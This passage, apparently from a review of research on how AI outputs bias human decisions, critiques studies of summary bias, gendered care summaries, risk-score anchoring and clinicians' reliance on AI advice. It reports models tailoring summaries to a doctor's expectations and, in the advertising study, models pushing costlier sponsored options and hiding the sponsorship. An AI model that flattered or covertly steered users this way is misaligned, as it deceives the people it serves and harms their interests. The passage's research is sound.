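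The conference's area chair also rejected the idea that all parts of an interview are equally valid, remarking that otherwise "there would be no point in summarization". This objection especially weakens the primacy score, because openings often introduce the subject, so even an excellent summary may resemble the opening more than the middle. The average differences are also small. For Llama-3-8B on reviews, similarity was 0.855 to the first third and 0.837 to the middle. Such differences were statistically significant, but with 1,000 texts even a very small difference can be significant. The team called its 0.05 margin a simple heuristic.

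The sampling method is also unclear. The preprint describes the Amazon reviews as randomly chosen, but the team told peer reviewers that it used the 1,000 longest, up to a limit of 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). If the second description is right, the results apply less well to the short reviews that most shoppers write.

### Eighteen attempts at correction

Alessa and colleagues also tried 18 ways of correcting the models, 15 for summaries and three for fact-checking. Some only change the prompt, for example by telling the model to be unbiased or to criticise and rewrite its draft. Others split or reorder the source, or change how the model picks each word. The table shows results for five of these methods on Amazon reviews with Llama-3-8B. Coverage is the summary's average similarity to the three parts of the source.

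| Method | Coverage | Primacy score | Tone changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.843 | 7.0% | 14.5% |
| Weighted summaries: summarise each third separately, at equal length | 0.910 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Mirostat decoding: keep the unpredictability of the wording steady | 0.902 | 15.5% | 13.8% |
| Shuffling: put the source's sentences in random order first | 0.891 | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| Weighted token decoding: make negative words less likely | 0.858 | 18.4% | 13.6% |
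| Self-awareness prompt: ask for full coverage and unchanged sentiment | 0.889 | 22.9% | 15.2% |

Every method improved coverage but worsened the primacy score. The pattern was nearly the same in the preprint's full results, which cover 15 methods, three models and two kinds of text. In those 90 comparisons with an uncorrected summary, the primacy score fell only once, from 5.4 to 4.2 percent, for Mirostat on Phi-3's review summaries.

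These methods may fail at their main purpose, or the score itself may be at fault. Giving each third of a review the same space should reduce any bias towards the opening, yet the score doubled. Shuffling should remove that bias altogether, since the model can't tell which sentences came first. If the researchers compared the summaries of shuffled reviews with the thirds of the original reviews, the rise to 11.5 percent must come from the opening's content rather than its position. Perhaps a summary that follows its source more closely also brings out differences between the thirds that a vague summary blurs. That would also fit the results for Qwen and Gemma, whose summaries had higher similarities and higher primacy scores than those of the other models.

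The effects on tone depended on the model. All 15 methods reduced tone changes in Phi-3's review summaries but increased them in Llama-3.2-3B's. Asking Llama-3.2-3B not to alter the sentiment raised its rate of tone changes from 14.9 to 24.0 percent. Weighted token decoding gave the lowest rate for Llama-3-8B on reviews, but it works by suppressing negative words, which would be dangerous in a medical summary.

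The fact-checking methods address a different problem, judging news items that postdate a model's training. Making the model state its confidence helped the smaller models most. On recent news, Phi-3 went from judging 8 percent of paired true and false items correctly to 29 percent, while Llama-3-8B slipped from 21 to 19 percent. UC San Diego's account of the study, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, says that no method worked in all cases. A designer who adopts one would have to test it on the intended model and documents, and check more than the score it is meant to improve.

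### The purchase experiment

The team added its experiment on readers after a reviewer objected that the study had only assumed an effect on them. According to UC San Diego, 70 people read either original reviews or generated summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. The researchers picked examples in which the tone had changed drastically, and their reply to the reviewer describes the originals as neutral or negative and the summaries as wrongly positive. Participants chose the product about 84 percent of the time after reading a summary and 52 percent after reading an original. They were also willing to pay 4.5 percent more.

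The paper's abstract and much of the press coverage give this result as "32% more likely" to buy. The increase from 52 to 84 percent is 32 percentage points, or about 62 percent in relative terms.

Accounts of the study's design differ. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that each person was assigned one kind of text and said whether they would buy the product. ScienceBlog describes a choice between two manufacturers, one with a positively slanted summary and the other with a text that kept its original tone. Under the first design, the 52 percent means that about half of the people wanted the product despite a lukewarm review, whereas under the second it is roughly what random choice would produce.

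The reported chi-squared value, a measure of how far the results depart from chance, is 78. Seventy participants making one decision each could not produce a value that high. With a gap of this size, it would take nearly 700 decisions, so each participant presumably made about ten. A standard chi-squared test is valid only for independent decisions, and several decisions by one person are not independent, so the result is less certain than the value implies. The gap is still large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

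The practical importance of this result depends on how common such summaries are. In the four models with a published breakdown, only about 4 percent of review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. The experiment therefore estimates the harm from a rare, severe error. Multiplying its 32 points by the 26 percent of summaries that changed tone in any direction would greatly overstate the effect.

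The experiment also doesn't isolate tone if, as the researchers' description suggests, it compared full reviews with summaries. Apart from any change in tone, a summary is shorter and tidier, and it drops details that might put a buyer off. To separate the effect of tone from these other differences, the researchers would need a third group reading summaries of the same length that kept the original tone.

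### Swapping one detail

Counterfactual pairs avoid this kind of confusion. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used them to test whether a model would summarise the same care needs differently for a man and a woman. The test used notes that social workers at a London local authority had written about older people.

Rickman first had Llama 3 copy out each note, correcting the typing errors, and then rewrite the clean copy with the gender changed. "Mrs Smith", an 87-year-old woman who can't move around her flat unaided, became "Mr Smith" with the same age, flat and difficulty. Rickman removed notes that would not describe a comparable situation after the swap, such as those mentioning domestic violence or a mastectomy. A program then checked that both versions had the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each, apart from gendered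 words. This left 617 pairs.

Four models summarised both versions at six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma were from 2024, while BART and T5 were from 2019 and served as a benchmark. Rickman applied the standard of counterfactual fairness, which requires that a system's output for a person would have been the same if only that person's gender had been different. Two summaries are seldom identical word for word, so the study compared tone, topics and word frequency.

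Tone proved hard to measure. Rickman tested three sentiment tools on the original notes before using them on the summaries, and dropped one because it gave different scores to the male and female versions of the same note. The other two tools' scores for the summaries were barely correlated (0.09). As summaries got longer, one tool rated them more positive and the other more negative. An audit that relies on a single classifier, as the one by Alessa and colleagues does, could therefore reach different conclusions with another equally credible tool.

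Both remaining tools scored Gemma's summaries as slightly more positive for women than for men, by 0.007 and 0.042 on scales from 0 to 1. Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure, and BART and T5 showed a few.

The more positive summaries were no advantage to the women because they referred to health less often. Gemma's summaries used 15,065 terms for physical health for men and 14,391 for women. For mental health, the counts were 3,623 and 3,351. The word "complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women, often in the phrase "complex medical history". "Despite" appeared 478 times for men and 753 times for women, often in statements that a woman was coping despite her impairments. In one pair of summaries, the man's said that he had gone to hospital after a fall and been treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. The woman's mentioned her fall and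 "subsequent health complications".

Care services go to people according to need, so a summary that makes someone sound less in need than they are can deprive them of help. Rickman also searched the summaries for 54 medical terms to see whether the models had invented diagnoses, and found 18 cases in about 1.6 million checks. Gemma had mostly left things out of the women's summaries or described them vaguely. A care manager who checked one of those summaries for false statements would usually have found none, and would have had to compare it with the man's summary to see the skew.

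The paired design gives strong evidence that gender caused the differences in Gemma's text. However, no care manager read the summaries, so the study does not show how these differences would affect the amount of care people receive. Rickman argues that they would affect decisions and that in-person assessments would only partly correct for them, which is plausible but untested here. The notes were at most 500 words long, far shorter than a full care record, and a model has more to leave out when the record is longer.

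*Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a 2026 commentary on such findings, concludes that its readers should treat the choice of model as a clinical decision. The contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 supports this, but a good result in one audit doesn't show that a model is suitable for other uses. Rickman cites another study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised material from Wikipedia.

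The same method could test many of the effects covered so far. An auditor could reorder the notes in a record, or change which of two treatments the patient is already receiving, and look for changes in the summary that the medical facts don't justify. But each test covers only the detail the auditor thought to change.

### Summaries that fit the doctor's expectations

Audits could usefully vary what the doctor seems to believe, because a model may fit its summary to that belief. Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan raised this problem in a 2024 viewpoint article in the medical journal *JAMA*. They compare a sycophantic model to an eager personal assistant who tailors answers to the boss's expectations, as Pulse+IT reports. A doctor who mentions a suspected diagnosis when asking for a summary might get one that dwells on the findings that support it. Every finding could be real, but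 the doctor would mistake the summary for independent support even though the suspicion had shaped it.

Goodman, Yi and Morgan also argue that a summary's length, organisation and tone can influence a doctor's interpretation, even unintentionally. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024) describes their example of a radiography report that mentions chills and a cough. The generated summary added "fever", which is false but completes a familiar pattern of illness, so a doctor is unlikely to question it and may settle on the wrong diagnosis. The error would barely change an accuracy score based on the number of wrong words.

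Their article illustrates its argument with examples and doesn't estimate how often either problem occurs. In a hospital study reported by TechTarget, doctors reviewing AI-drafted discharge summaries did find misplaced emphasis, noting details that deserved more attention than the drafts gave them. Goodman proposes standards that go beyond accuracy and include stress tests for sycophancy and for small but clinically important errors, according to EHRIntelligence. A tester could check for sycophancy with a counterfactual pair, requesting two summaries of the same record, mentioning suspected pneumonia in one request and suspected heart failure in the other, and comparing which findings come first and which are left out. Some difference would be legitimate, since doctors often want a summary that bears on their question, but findings that count against either suspected diagnosis should appear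 in both summaries.

### When the operator has something to sell

In the audits so far, nobody asked the models to slant their output. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the company running a chatbot earns money from advertisers and its interests conflict with the user's. For example, a model might recommend a sponsored product that costs more but is no better, or interrupt a purchase to suggest a sponsored alternative.

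In one test, 23 models helped a user choose between two flights, one of which was sponsored and cost nearly twice as much as the other. The instructions suggested favouring the sponsor but did not require it, according to a summary by the marketing company Goodie. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of cases, Qwen 3 Next in 70 percent and GPT-5.1 in about 50 percent. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus had the lowest rates, at 37 and 28 percent.

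Models that avoided favoring sponsored options in one situation could favor them in another. Feedbagel's *Study Finds Most AI Chatbots Prioritize Ad Revenue Over User Welfare* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 was in the middle of the range on flights, but brought up sponsored alternatives in 94 percent of cases in a test of whether models would disrupt a purchase. Some models also concealed prices. According to WisPaper (2026), models hid the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average, and Claude 4.5 Opus refused to promote harmful services even when told to.

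Hiding the sponsorship does more damage than the recommendation alone. A user who knows that an airline has paid for its place can discount the advice. If the sponsorship is hidden, the user has good reason to treat the more expensive flight as the model's best suggestion. Checking the facts wouldn't help, because the flight exists and the stated departure time may be correct.

These models were far more capable than those in the two audits of summaries, though their makers have since released successors. The results show that greater capability doesn't by itself make a model favor the user's interests. The wide spread between models also suggests that developers can influence how far a model follows an operator's commercial wishes. But the percentages come from particular instructions and scenarios, and a firmer or gentler prompt could change them considerably. They also measure recommendations,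 not purchases. Experiments with human shoppers would be needed to show how many people would follow the recommendations.

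## Experiments with the public: search summaries, risk scores and chatbot advice

Researchers can audit outputs to count how often they are skewed, but they need experiments on readers to find out whether the skew changes what people think or do. They usually assign participants at random to see different versions of an output, then compare their answers. Most participants come from online panels, which supply large numbers cheaply. These participants seldom know much about the subject and their answers have few consequences for them, so the results are an imperfect guide to how a judge or a doctor would behave.

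### One-sided search summaries

For *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed mock search pages to 2,004 American adults in April 2025. Each page covered one of four disputed health topics: raw milk, fluoride in tap water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. It listed 12 results in random order, with four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. A control group of about 400 people saw only these results. The rest also saw a 100-word "AI Overview" at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written the overviews on instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The overviews used only the headlines and snippets already on the page, so they gave readers no facts that the control group lacked.

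Participants then rated the topic on three six-point scales (bad to good, harmful to beneficial, foolish to wise), and the team averaged the three ratings into an attitude score. Participants also said how likely they were to consume the product and whether they supported a policy on it, such as restricting sales of raw milk. The table gives the shift towards the summary's side, compared with seeing no summary. Cohen's d is that shift divided by the standard deviation of the answers.

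| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 points (d = 0.25) | 0.40 points (d = 0.27) |
| Intention | 0.15 points (d = 0.09), not significant | 0.35 points (d = 0.21) |
| Policy support | 0.06 points (d = 0.04), not significant | 0.34 points (d = 0.23) |

A d of 0.25 is a small effect. A randomly chosen reader of the benefit summary would have a more favourable attitude than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 57 percent of the time. But a search company that wanted to influence opinion could choose which of the two summaries to show, and attitudes were about 0.77 points higher after the benefit summary than after the harm summary, a d of roughly 0.5.

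Only the harm summaries significantly changed intentions and policy support. But when the team compared the two effects directly, the difference was not significant for any outcome, so these results don't show that warnings persuade people more than promises do. Participants rated the harm summaries as more useful, but not as more trustworthy.

These shifts are small compared with those in the purchase experiment that UC San Diego described. People who read a summary in that experiment apparently did not have the original review beside it, whereas participants in the search experiment had the other side of the argument on the same page.

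### Why this is not a pure framing effect

The benefit and harm summaries described different facts. The summary in favour of raw milk mentioned asthma, allergies and the immune system, while GPT-4o wrote the harm summary from results about dangerous bacteria, bird flu and kidney failure. Unlike the disease problem, the experiment therefore measures the effect of selection, where a summary of a balanced page repeats only half of it.

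Readers could have had a fair reason to change their views. Someone who sees an overview that lists only benefits may infer that they outweigh the harms, because an honest summariser would normally mention serious dangers. Participants did not know that the researchers had told the model to take one side. If they made a mistake, it was to trust the model's selection, and they had little means of checking how it chose what to include.

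The summary may also have taken attention away from the search results. People spent about as long on pages with a summary as on pages without one, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that extra exposure did not cause the effect. But the pages with a summary had about 100 more words, so people must have skimmed or skipped something to read them in the same time. Part of the effect could therefore come from reading less of the balanced material, which eye tracking could check.

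About 1,200 of the 1,608 people with a summary on their page seem to have read it. This estimate comes from the reported statistics for the questions about its usefulness, which went only to people who had noticed and read it. If the others were unaffected, the shift among readers was about a third larger than the average for all 1,608.

Some of the material was also false, and the team corrected it with participants afterwards. The raw milk summary, for example, included the false claim that the milk contains bacteria that help people digest lactose. The experiment therefore tested summaries that were faithful to their sources but not necessarily true.

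### How much the position mattered

Xu and colleagues expected a summary at the top of the page to act as an anchor. The summary's position affected attitudes, but it accounted for only about 0.4 percent of the variation that topic, familiarity and trust in AI left unexplained (a partial eta squared of 0.004). By the same measure, having a summary at all accounted for 5.2 percent. Position had no significant effect on intentions or policy support.

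The published differences imply that the benefit summary moved attitudes by about 0.45 points at the top of the page and 0.30 in the middle, while the harm summary moved them by about 0.53 and 0.27 points. The difference between positions was significant only for the harm summary. Summaries placed among the results still had at least half the effect of those at the top, which is hard to explain if readers were mainly anchoring on whatever came first. Moving a one-sided summary down the page would therefore not have solved the problem.

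Position could matter more in ordinary use. The researchers asked people to browse the page, so most probably reached the middle, whereas someone with a quick question may stop at the top. They also designed the experiment to detect effects of d = 0.20 or more, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

Benefit summaries had more effect on people who knew less about the topic and on people who trusted AI more. This fits the idea that people rely on a summary when they have little other information. The evidence is weaker than for the main result because these comparisons were exploratory and participants rated their familiarity after seeing the page, so the summary could have influenced their ratings.

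The experiment took only minutes. Participants could not click on the results or choose their own search terms, the sources were fictitious, and nobody checked whether participants later drank raw milk. The experiment shows that a one-sided summary can shift opinion immediately, even when the opposing evidence is visible.

### Risk scores as anchors

A number leaves less room for selective emphasis than a paragraph, but it can still shift a reader's judgement. Vaccaro and Waldo tested this with COMPAS, software that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime.

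In their first experiment, 225 people recruited online judged 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each profile gave the defendant's race, sex, age, charge and criminal record. A third of the participants saw only the profile, and a third also saw the COMPAS score. The rest saw the profile, the score and a warning that some studies had questioned whether such scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. The warning was based on wording from the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Participants gave each defendant a risk score and predicted whether that person would reoffend within two years. Those who got more than 65 percent right received a $2 bonus.

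The scores made no significant difference to accuracy. Predictions were right 54.2 percent of the time without the score, 51.0 percent with it and 53.5 percent with the score and the warning. COMPAS alone was right 65.0 percent of the time, so participants would have done better by copying it. In their comments, some participants said they had ignored the score, while others said they had used it as a starting point or to confirm a view they already held.

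In the second experiment, one group saw each defendant's real score lowered by three points and another saw it raised by three, with scores kept between 0 and 10. Participants' own ratings of the same 40 defendants averaged 3.88 in the low-score group and 5.96 in the high-score group. The two displayed scores for each defendant differed by at most six points, so the gap in ratings implies an anchoring index of at least 0.35. Vaccaro and Waldo calculated an average index of 0.57 across the defendants.

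A score could shift people's ratings this far in the second experiment without making people more accurate in the first, because the first checked yes-or-no predictions and the second measured movement along a scale. A participant can raise a rating from 3 to 5 and still predict that the defendant will not reoffend. The Iowa physicians' estimates also shifted without a matching change in their choices.

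Vaccaro and Waldo call the effect a cognitive bias, but Collins's objection to the word "anchoring" applies here too. Participants had no reason to suspect that anyone had tampered with the scores. COMPAS was also more accurate than they were, so an index of 0.57 does not prove that they moved too far. A random number makes a cleaner test. Vaccaro and Waldo cite an experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack in which judges rolled loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter. The judges gave an average of five months after a low roll and eight after a high one.

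Courts and regulators often rely on a human decision-maker to catch the software's errors. The results with altered scores undermine that safeguard, because people's ratings followed the wrong score even though the errors were large and people could see the facts of each case.

### The chance of violence or of no violence

The wording of a risk can also change how people respond to it, even when the number is correct. In *The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions*, Scurich and John (2011) studied decisions to confine someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will. According to *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania* (Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues, 2016), describing a person as 26 percent likely to be violent led to more decisions to confine than describing the person as 74 percent likely to be nonviolent.

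Unlike the search summaries, these two statements are a true counterfactual pair. Each can be calculated from the other by subtraction, so a reader who treats them differently is responding to the wording. Ruback and colleagues attribute the effect to loss aversion. Alternatively, readers may take a stated chance of violence as a hint that the writer is worried about violence. The size of the risk may matter too. At 26 percent, the case for confinement is debatable, so a small change in wording can affect the decision. The same change would probably have little effect on decisions about a person with a 2 percent risk.

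Ruback and colleagues mention that people perceive more risk in a frequency such as "1 in 10" than in the equivalent "10 percent", probably because they can picture the one person. They also mention that clinical psychologists in forensic settings were less willing to release someone when the description of past violence was vivid. When software drafts a risk report, a template that nobody has tested on readers usually determines both the number format and how vivid the description is.

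A later experiment found no framing effect. In *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*, Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023) gave 246 people who work in pretrial courts descriptions of someone awaiting trial. The descriptions presented the risk as the chance of either success or failure, and as either a probability or a frequency. Neither difference affected whether participants recommended release with or without conditions.

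These participants were professionals, and their decision was milder than confinement. Either difference could explain the result. They also seem to have made limited use of the risk information. When the person in the description was White, they were more likely to recommend conditions if the risk was high than if it was low, but the level of risk made no difference when the person was Black. Rewording a risk can't have much influence on readers who respond so little to its size. The two experiments suggest that this kind of framing works in some settings, and that a designer should test it on the intended readers before assuming it will work on them.

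### When advice weakens a bias

AI advice can also reduce the effect of a bias that comes from somewhere else. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company that began as a British government unit, ran a trial in August 2025 with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes the trial, in which participants answered questions designed to trigger known biases. One group had no help. A second could choose to consult a chatbot built on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, and a third had to exchange at least one message with it before answering. The fourth had to use a reflective version of the chatbot, which was instructed to help people think by asking questions instead of giving answers.

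In the anchoring question, participants judged whether the number of babies born in the United States each day was above or below an anchor of either 100 or 50,000. They were told that the anchor was random, and then gave their own estimates. The correct answer is about 9,900.

Two of the other questions concerned past events that should not affect the next choice. In the sunk-cost question, a club had paid either $300 or $30 towards a hotel meeting room, and participants could stay with the hotel or switch to a better, free room at the library. In the outcome-bias question, a taxi driver had taken a route with an 11 percent chance of delay instead of one with a 15 percent chance, and the passenger had either caught or missed a flight. Participants then chose the route for the next trip. In the last question, participants could choose an online magazine subscription for $59 or a print and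 online bundle for $125. Half of them also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription for $125, which makes the bundle look like a bargain.

| Measure of bias | No AI | AI optional | AI shown | Reflective AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor's effect on the median estimate | 24,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Extra share staying with the hotel after the larger payment | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points | 24 points |
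| Extra share switching route after a missed flight | 32 points | 26 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Fall in share choosing the cheap subscription when the decoy was present | 10 points | 18 points | 30 points | 17 points |

The anchors were 49,900 apart, so the anchoring index was about 0.48 without AI and 0.04 with the AI's advice shown. This reduction is much larger than for the other biases, apparently because the chatbot was allowed to give its best guess and most people adopted it. In BIT's regression figures, the median estimates for the low and high anchors were 589 and about 24,200 without AI, compared with about 8,800 and 9,700 with it. Both medians with AI were close to the official figure.

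The trial shows that people will drop a random number in favour of a better-informed one, but not that they became better at resisting anchors. The index falls whenever everyone moves to the same answer, right or wrong. If the chatbot had confidently given 30,000 and people had followed it, the index would have fallen just as far while the estimates got worse.

The sunk-cost question also has a flaw. If the club had paid only $30, keeping the hotel meant paying another $270 on the day, while if it had paid $300, it owed nothing more. Someone with a private reason to prefer the hotel could sensibly keep it when nothing more was due but give it up when $270 was. Some of the 29-point gap may therefore reflect the remaining bill, which ought to matter, rather than the money already spent.

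### The decoy and other bad advice

The advice made matters worse when the decoy was present. Without AI, the decoy did not lead more people to choose the bundle, contrary to earlier studies. The cheap option's share fell by 10 points, which apparently went to the decoy itself. With the advice shown, the cheap option's share fell by 30 points.

BIT found a likely cause when it tried out the chatbot. When there were only two options, the chatbot sometimes described the expensive one as an anchor meant to mislead buyers, which steered them towards the cheap subscription. When the decoy was present, the chatbot correctly explained that the print-only option pushes people towards the bundle, but then recommended the bundle as the most logical choice. The bundle is better than print alone at the same price, but that doesn't show it is worth $66 more than the online subscription, and the decoy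 works by drawing attention away from that comparison. A reader who saw the chatbot explain the decoy would have had good reason to believe that its recommendation had allowed for the decoy's effect.

BIT's *Align AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) describes a different experiment, in which people picked up a model's bias. Participants judged faces that researchers had designed to be evenly split between happy and sad, and called 53 percent of them sad. A model trained on those judgements amplified the bias, labelling 65 percent sad. People who then received the model's advice came to call 61 percent sad, an increase that did not occur with advice from other people. In both studies people followed the advice, and its quality determined whether they became more or less biased.

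### What people kept, and who finished

The reflective chatbot did not significantly reduce anchoring, sunk-cost bias or outcome bias. With the low anchor, its users' median estimate was about 300, even lower than without AI. Participants who didn't know the birth rate could not learn it from questions that encouraged them to think. The chatbot did affect answers to a pair of moral dilemmas. Participants judged whether it was acceptable to kill one person to save five, first by switching a train to another track and then by pushing a man in front of it, and their two answers were more alike than in the group without AI. BIT suggests that the chatbot made people notice the similarity between the cases, but many philosophers think the cases differ and would not count the change as an improvement.

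BIT also removed the chatbot and gave everyone two new questions, one about gym memberships with a decoy option and one about a cinema ticket already paid for. The groups showed no significant differences in either bias. The advice had not taught people to spot the same problem in a new setting, whatever it had done for their earlier answers.

The trial's largest weakness is that many people dropped out. The share of starters who finished was 94 percent without AI, 83 percent with optional AI, 70 percent when they had to use the chatbot and 65 percent with the reflective version. Waiting for the chatbot's replies lengthened the survey from a median of six minutes to almost ten. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but the chatbot affected who stayed to the end. Those who finished were younger on average than those who left, and they may also have been more patient or careful,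 which would make them less prone to bias with or without advice.

BIT calculated how far its results could change if the people who left had been the most extreme cases, and found that some effects could shrink substantially or reverse. For the sunk-cost result, if people without AI had quit at the same rate as those shown advice, about a quarter of those who finished would have left. If these were the people whose answers contributed most to the bias, removing them would cut the gap without AI from 29 points to about 5, below the 16 points with AI. Such an extreme pattern is unlikely, but a milder version could account for part of the apparent benefit.

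Drop-out is a less convincing explanation for the anchoring result, because the people who stayed would have to have happened to know the American birth rate, whichever anchor they saw. The finding that people copied the chatbot's answer is therefore fairly secure, but the sizes of the sunk-cost, outcome-bias and decoy effects are uncertain. The group with optional AI is also the better guide to everyday use, since people who abandon a survey when they have to consult a chatbot would probably not consult one by choice. In that group, the anchor's effect fell by more than half, but the small reductions in sunk-cost and outcome bias could be due to chance.

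## Experiments with doctors: wording, timing and the pull of a number

Unlike most people recruited online, doctors know their subject and can often check an output against the scan or record. Experiments with doctors can therefore show whether presentation still matters to experts, but few of them vary the presentation. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Only two varied the style of the advice, and only one varied whether it came before or after the professional's own judgement.

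### A recommendation or a flag

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) is one of the two studies of style. In it, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether a summary described the man as Caucasian or African-American and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

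One group worked without AI. The other four saw suggestions from a language model, GPT-2, which the researchers had trained in two versions. The unbiased version suggested calling the police equally often regardless of the man's race or religion, while the biased version suggested it much more often for African-American and Muslim men. For each version, one group saw a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") and another saw a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

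The table shows how the man's race or religion changed the odds that participants would call the police. A figure above 1 means they called the police more often for African-American men than for Caucasian men, or more often for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary didn't mention.

| Group | Clinicians, African-American | Clinicians, Muslim | Non-experts, African-American | Non-experts, Muslim |
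|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the four odds ratios for the biased recommendation differ significantly from 1. If clinicians sent the police to 20 percent of Caucasian men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they sent the police to about 28 percent of African-American men. Clinicians were about as susceptible as non-experts.

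Adam and colleagues also measured how much a suggestion to call the police raised the odds that participants would do so. For clinicians using the biased model, the odds ratio was 2.82 with recommendations and 0.87 with flags, so the flags had no detectable effect. The difference between recommendations and flags is far too large to be chance. The evidence on racial disparity is weaker because the researchers analysed each group separately. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the gap between 1.54 and 1.12 for clinicians could easily be chance, although the corresponding gap for Muslim men is clearer.

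The flag and the recommendation differed in content as well as wording. When the model favoured medical help, participants in the recommendation groups were told so, while those in the flag groups saw no flag. The flag also left out how serious the risk was. Advice to call the police implies that the danger is great enough to justify it, whereas a "risk of violence" might be slight. A rational reader could therefore give the flag less weight because it gives less information. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophy paper on AI decision support, similarly distinguishes systems that recommend an action, which have to presuppose a value judgement, from descriptive systems, which leave that judgement to the person, though the information they provide isn't neutral either.

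The recommendation may also have become a default that people hesitated to overrule, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. To separate these explanations, researchers could attach a message to every call. Some participants would read "high risk of violence" or "low risk of violence", and others would read "call the police" or "send medical help". Everyone would know in advance what level of risk counted as high, so any remaining difference between the groups would come from the wording.

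Flags also weakened the influence of the unbiased model. Its odds ratio for clinicians was 2.74 with recommendations and 1.57 with flags, and non-experts showed no clear sign of following its flags. Switching to flags would protect people from a bad model but would also reduce the benefit of a good one. The experiment can't show which effect is larger, because it recorded whom participants called but not whether that was the right choice.

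Showing no flag can also affect doctors' judgment. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear. They also spent less time looking at the cancers.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the hotline experiment. The summaries stated race and religion outright, which may have put participants on their guard, so the lack of bias in the group without AI may not carry over to real calls. The researchers also removed 2,347 duplicate responses from non-experts, over four times the number of non-experts they kept. They removed only 15 from clinicians, so the clinicians' results are probably more reliable.

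### Before or after the doctor decides

If an early suggestion acts as an anchor, asking doctors to commit to an answer first should weaken its effect. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and recorded which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the output and could revise. For each finding, the AI gave a confidence score, and a red triangle marked every score of 60 percent or more.

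The radiologists who saw the AI from the start recorded 71 percent of the findings it had marked, compared with 65 percent for those who answered first. The difference was most visible around the cut-off:

| AI confidence | AI shown from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| 55 to 59 percent (no triangle) | 20% recorded as present | 25% recorded as present |
| 60 to 65 percent (triangle) | 48% recorded as present | 40% recorded as present |

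The group that answered first changed only 70 of its 10,560 answers after seeing the AI. Most of its 15-point rise must therefore reflect what was visible in the X-rays. The other group's answers rose by 28 points, leaving about 13 points for the effect of seeing the triangle early. A statistical model fitted to all the scores gives the same figure.

This is unusually good evidence that presentation influenced experts, because the triangle gave almost no information beyond the score displayed beside it. But anchoring may not be the cause. The form had "no" filled in as the answer to all 33 questions, and a triangle may have drawn attention to a finding that a busy reader would have left at the default. The effect also nearly disappeared for findings that needed immediate care. The radiologists recorded 67 percent of the marked critical findings when they saw the AI from the start and 65 percent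 when they answered before seeing it. For non-critical findings, the figures were 76 and 65 percent. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison after seeing their main results, so it needs repeating.

Answering before seeing the AI's output made little difference to accuracy. The AI alone was right about 94 percent of the findings, the radiologists who saw its output from the start about 91 percent, and those who answered first about 90 percent. For findings on which experts usually agree, seeing the output early raised accuracy from 94 to 96 percent when the AI was right and lowered it from 66 to 62 percent when it was wrong. With so few participants, differences this small could be due to chance.

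The group that answered first may have had the opposite problem. When its members disagreed with the AI, they revised only 5 percent of their answers, even though the AI was more accurate. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) call this self-anchoring. They analysed four studies with 330 clinicians and compared how often people wrongly kept their own answer with how often they rightly adopted the AI's. On the resulting index, where 1 would be an even balance, the value for a study of MRI scans was 6.94.

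Campagner and colleagues also warn against treating agreement with an AI as evidence that it influenced the doctor. In Fogliato's study, radiologists in both groups agreed with the AI on about 90 percent of findings, mainly because any one dog has few of the 33 findings and both the radiologist and the AI marked most of them absent.

### A second opinion that repeats the first

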